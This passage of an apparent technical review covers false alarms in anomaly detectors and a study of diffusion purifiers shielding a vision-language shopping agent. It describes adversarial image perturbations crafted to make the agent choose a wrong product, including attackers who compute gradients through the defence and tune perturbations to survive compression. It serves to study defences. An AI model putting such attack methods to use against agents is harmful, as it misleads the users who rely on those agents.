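Detecting 3 of 9 unsafe plans is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 12% to 65%. Yu and colleagues also say their version of SelfOracle is a simple reference point that may do worse than the original. Still, the weak result is plausible, because a driving model can make a bad plan on an ordinary-looking street. The test may even have helped SelfOracle, because the rebuilt scenes contained visual faults when the car left the recorded route. These faults raised the reconstruction error, and a real camera would not produce them.

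### False alarms in inspection

Reconstruction error should work better for factory inspection than for driving. *Dual-Mode Deep Anomaly Detection for Medical Manufacturing* (2025) argues that stable factory conditions let autoencoders work well even with small datasets.

False alarms can still be very common. In *Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge* (2026), a plain autoencoder flagged 140 of 229 defect-free images, or 61%. A modified version, trained to give more weight to edges, flagged 113, or 49%. Its overall accuracy of 54.6% implies that it caught all 20 defective images in the test. Labelling every image defect-free would have scored 92.0%, so accuracy is a poor measure when most images are normal. A second network checks the flagged images, so each false alarm uses extra computing time rather than wasting good fabric.

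A ground-penetrating radar survey had far fewer false alarms. In *Unsupervised Detection of Underground Tunnels in Ground-Penetrating Radar Using Depth-Restricted Reconstruction Scoring* (2026), an autoencoder flagged 18 of 966 normal sections, or 1.9%. That is still about 43 separate false alarms per kilometre, though this estimate comes from only 115 metres of normal ground. The worst false alarm came from a strong, continuous reflection that was rare in the training surveys.

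Frequent false rejects slow production and reduce operators' trust in the system, but filtering alarms too aggressively can hide real defects, according to *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026). *Integration of deep generative Anomaly Detection algorithm in high-speed industrial line* (2026), a study of pharmaceutical inspection, lists hardware and throughput limits alongside accuracy.

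The fabric and radar results come from fixed test sets. The detectors' false alarm rate in daily use is largely unknown because published logs of false alarms are hard to find.

### Cleaning images for an agent

The most realistic test of cleaning appears in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, November 2026), which put diffusion purifiers in front of an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. In one task, the agent answered questions about text in photographs. In the other, it chose a requested product from five on a shop page of 960 × 540 pixels. Each task was a single decision, whereas a real agent would take many steps on a live website.

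The diffusion model works on images of 256 × 256 pixels, so earlier purifiers shrink the whole input to that size. Lin and colleagues also tried cutting the input into overlapping tiles of that size, cleaning each one and blending the results, which keeps the original resolution. Their main purifier was Divide and Conquer, from 2025, which adds more noise inside a mask of supposedly important areas than outside it. They ran it with its original 200 denoising steps and with only 4.

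They also tested SSNI, which estimates the noise level from the input, and DiffCAP, which uses another network's description of the image to determine when to stop adding noise. The table gives the drop in accuracy on clean images in percentage points, with 95% intervals. A negative value means that accuracy rose.

| Purifier | Text questions (250) | Shop pages (200) |
|---|---|---|
| Divide and Conquer, 4 steps, resized | 35.7 (29.5 to 42.0) | 16.5 (11.3 to 22.0) |
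| Divide and Conquer, 4 steps, native resolution | 4.0 (0.5 to 7.6) | 3.0 (−0.3 to 6.5) |
| Divide and Conquer, 200 steps, native resolution | 11.4 (7.7 to 15.3) | 3.0 (−0.5 to 6.5) |
| SSNI, native resolution | 2.8 (0.4 to 5.5) | 2.5 (0.0 to 5.5) |
| DiffCAP, native resolution | −0.8 (−3.1 to 1.5) | 1.0 (−1.0 to 3.0) |

Resizing does so much harm because the answer often depends on a few small letters. If a photograph 1,024 pixels wide shrinks to 256, letters 20 pixels tall become 5 pixels tall. On a shop page, each product photo shrinks from 176 × 176 pixels to about 47 × 83. On 1,000 further text questions, scores fell by 41.5 points with resizing (38.3 to 44.6) and by 5.9 points at native resolution (4.0 to 7.9).

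Because the purifier's noise is random, the number of points lost also depends on how many times it runs. The 4.0-point loss comes from a vote over 20 runs, while individual runs lost 10.8 points on average. The 200-step version's 11.4-point loss is also an average over individual runs, so the extra steps brought no clear benefit.

### Visible perturbations on shop pages

In the main attack on the shop pages, the attacker changed the photo of one wrong product to make the agent choose it. The attacker knew the agent's model but not the purifier. The perturbation budget was 64/255, eight times the usual one on CIFAR-10. The changes were plainly visible, but people could still recognise the products. The attacker designed them to survive JPEG compression, resizing, noise and blur, since websites often process images in these ways. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 37 of 60 pages.

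Stronger cleaning also destroys more of the image, so Lin and colleagues compared Divide and Conquer with low-compute transformations that reduced accuracy on clean images by a similar amount. Divide and Conquer reduced it by 3.0 points, and for each kind of transformation, they chose the setting with the largest reduction that did not exceed this.

| Treatment | Clean cost, points | Accuracy on 60 attacked pages |
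|---|---|---|
| Divide and Conquer, 4 steps | 3.0 | 85.0% (76.7 to 92.5) |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% (28.3 to 51.7) |
| Reduction to 3 bits per colour value | 3.0 | 40.0% (28.3 to 51.7) |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 8/255 | 2.5 | 33.8% (22.9 to 45.0) |
| SSNI | 2.5 | 56.7% (43.3 to 68.3) |
| DiffCAP | 1.0 | 31.7% (20.0 to 43.3) |

The purifier beat the best low-compute transformation by 45.0 points (30.8 to 55.8). Very heavy JPEG compression, at quality 10, raised accuracy on attacked pages to 68.3% but lowered accuracy on clean pages by 7.5 points. The purifier also led on 273 new pages with a wider set of perturbations, with 83.2% accuracy against at most 44.0% for the transformations. With a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, its accuracy was 78.3% against at most 28.3%. DiffCAP did no better than JPEG, so using a diffusion model is not enough by itself.

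On text questions, the attacker used the smaller budget of 8/255. On 126 photographs, Divide and Conquer raised accuracy from 22.8% to 87.6% (82.0 to 92.6). JPEG compression at quality 20 gave 66.9%, but this fell to 57.1% when the attacker also prepared for compression that strong. A transformation that takes little compute can therefore look effective because the attacker planned for a milder setting.

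Some of the shop-page perturbations were smooth changes in brightness and colour. After Divide and Conquer had cleaned the page, the attacked photo still contained a median of 91% of the perturbations' energy (the sum of the squared pixel changes). The agent still usually chose the right product, as the theory of cleaning allows.

### Estimated noise levels and masks

Removing the mask from Divide and Conquer, which gave the whole page the lower noise level, barely changed the results. Accuracy on attacked pages was 87.5% with the mask and 84.2% without it, a difference of 3.3 points (−1.7 to 9.2). On the 273 new pages, the difference was 1.6 points (−0.7 to 4.0).

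SSNI's estimates did worse than a fixed noise level. When every page got the same noise level, chosen to match SSNI's accuracy on clean pages, accuracy on attacked pages was 75.0%, which was 18.3 points higher than with SSNI (8.3 to 30.0). On the new pages, the difference was 17.9 points (12.8 to 23.4).

SSNI is meant to add more noise to attacked photos, but its estimate rose by only about 1% when the perturbation was smooth. A smooth perturbation resembles ordinary picture content, much as blur does to a detector based on reconstruction error.

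### When the attacker knows the purifier

An informed attacker calculated gradients through the whole defence for each page. The table compares this attacker with an unaware one who had eight prepared perturbations per page. "Stronger noise" is a version of Divide and Conquer with more noise outside the mask, which increased its performance drop on clean pages to 5.3 points.

| Defence | Pages | Unaware attacker | Informed attacker |
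|---|---|---|---|
| Divide and Conquer, 4 steps | 60 | 87.5% | 57.5% (45.0 to 70.0) |
| The same, stronger noise | 60 | 89.2% | 80.8% (70.8 to 90.0) |
| One fixed noise level | 60 | 85.0% | 50.8% (38.3 to 63.3) |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% (1.7 to 16.7) |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 16/255 | 60 | 39.6% | 12.1% (5.0 to 20.0) |
| SSNI | 20 | 45.0% | 30.0% (10.0 to 50.0) |
| DiffCAP | 20 | 25.0% | 10.0% (0.0 to 25.0) |

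The low-compute transformations lost most of their protection, while Divide and Conquer kept about two thirds of its accuracy, but the purifiers' figures may still be too high. When Lin and colleagues ran a longer attack on 20 pages, accuracy fell by another 15.0 points (2.5 to 30.0) with the fixed noise level, but by only 2.5 points with Divide and Conquer.

They also checked for hidden gradients by varying the attack budget on 10 pages. Accuracy with Divide and Conquer was 70% at 8/255, 75% at 24/255 and 30% at 128/255. Athalye and colleagues list a larger budget that doesn't help the attacker as a warning sign, but 10 pages are too few to show whether gradients are hidden here. The 80.8% result for stronger noise therefore needs a harder test.

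### Delay and lost detail

Lin and colleagues timed single runs on Nvidia H100 processors, but each decision requires several runs. The last column assumes the runs happen one after another.

| Purifier | Seconds per run, shop page | Runs per decision | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide and Conquer, 4 steps, resized | 0.29 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Divide and Conquer, 4 steps | 1.05 | 4 | 4.2 |
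| DiffCAP | 0.57 | 8 | 4.6 |
| SSNI | 12.35 | 10 | 124 |
| Divide and Conquer, 200 steps | 45.57 | 4 | 182 |

Questions about text take longer because the purifier needs more votes to keep the loss of accuracy on unaltered images low. The 4-step purifier takes 1.41 seconds per run, so 20 runs take about 28 seconds per photograph. A delay of a few seconds per page might be acceptable for a shopping agent, but Alpamayo plans a new path ten times a second. In a test by Grewal and colleagues, SelfOracle took 12.8 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor.

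Suppose one shop page in 1,000 carries the visible attack. Cleaning all 1,000 pages with the 4-step purifier would take about 70 minutes of processing. If cleaning lowered accuracy on pages without the attack by 3.0 points, it would cause about 30 wrong choices and prevent, on average, about half of one. It would raise overall accuracy only if more than about 6% of pages carried the attack. On new pages the drop was only 1.0 point, which lowers that threshold to about 2%. Both estimates of the drop are compatible with zero. Someone might still accept the extra mistakes if a choice forced by an attacker did much more harm than an ordinary error.

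Lin and colleagues found that cleaning only the product photos on a page reduced the agent's performance on unaltered images about as much as cleaning the whole page (1.05 times the loss, range 0.95 to 1.16). This is because the agent's choice depends on those photos.

Cleaning only flagged pages would avoid most of the delay and most of the loss of accuracy on unaltered pages, but a detector that relied on SSNI's estimate would miss most of the smooth perturbations.
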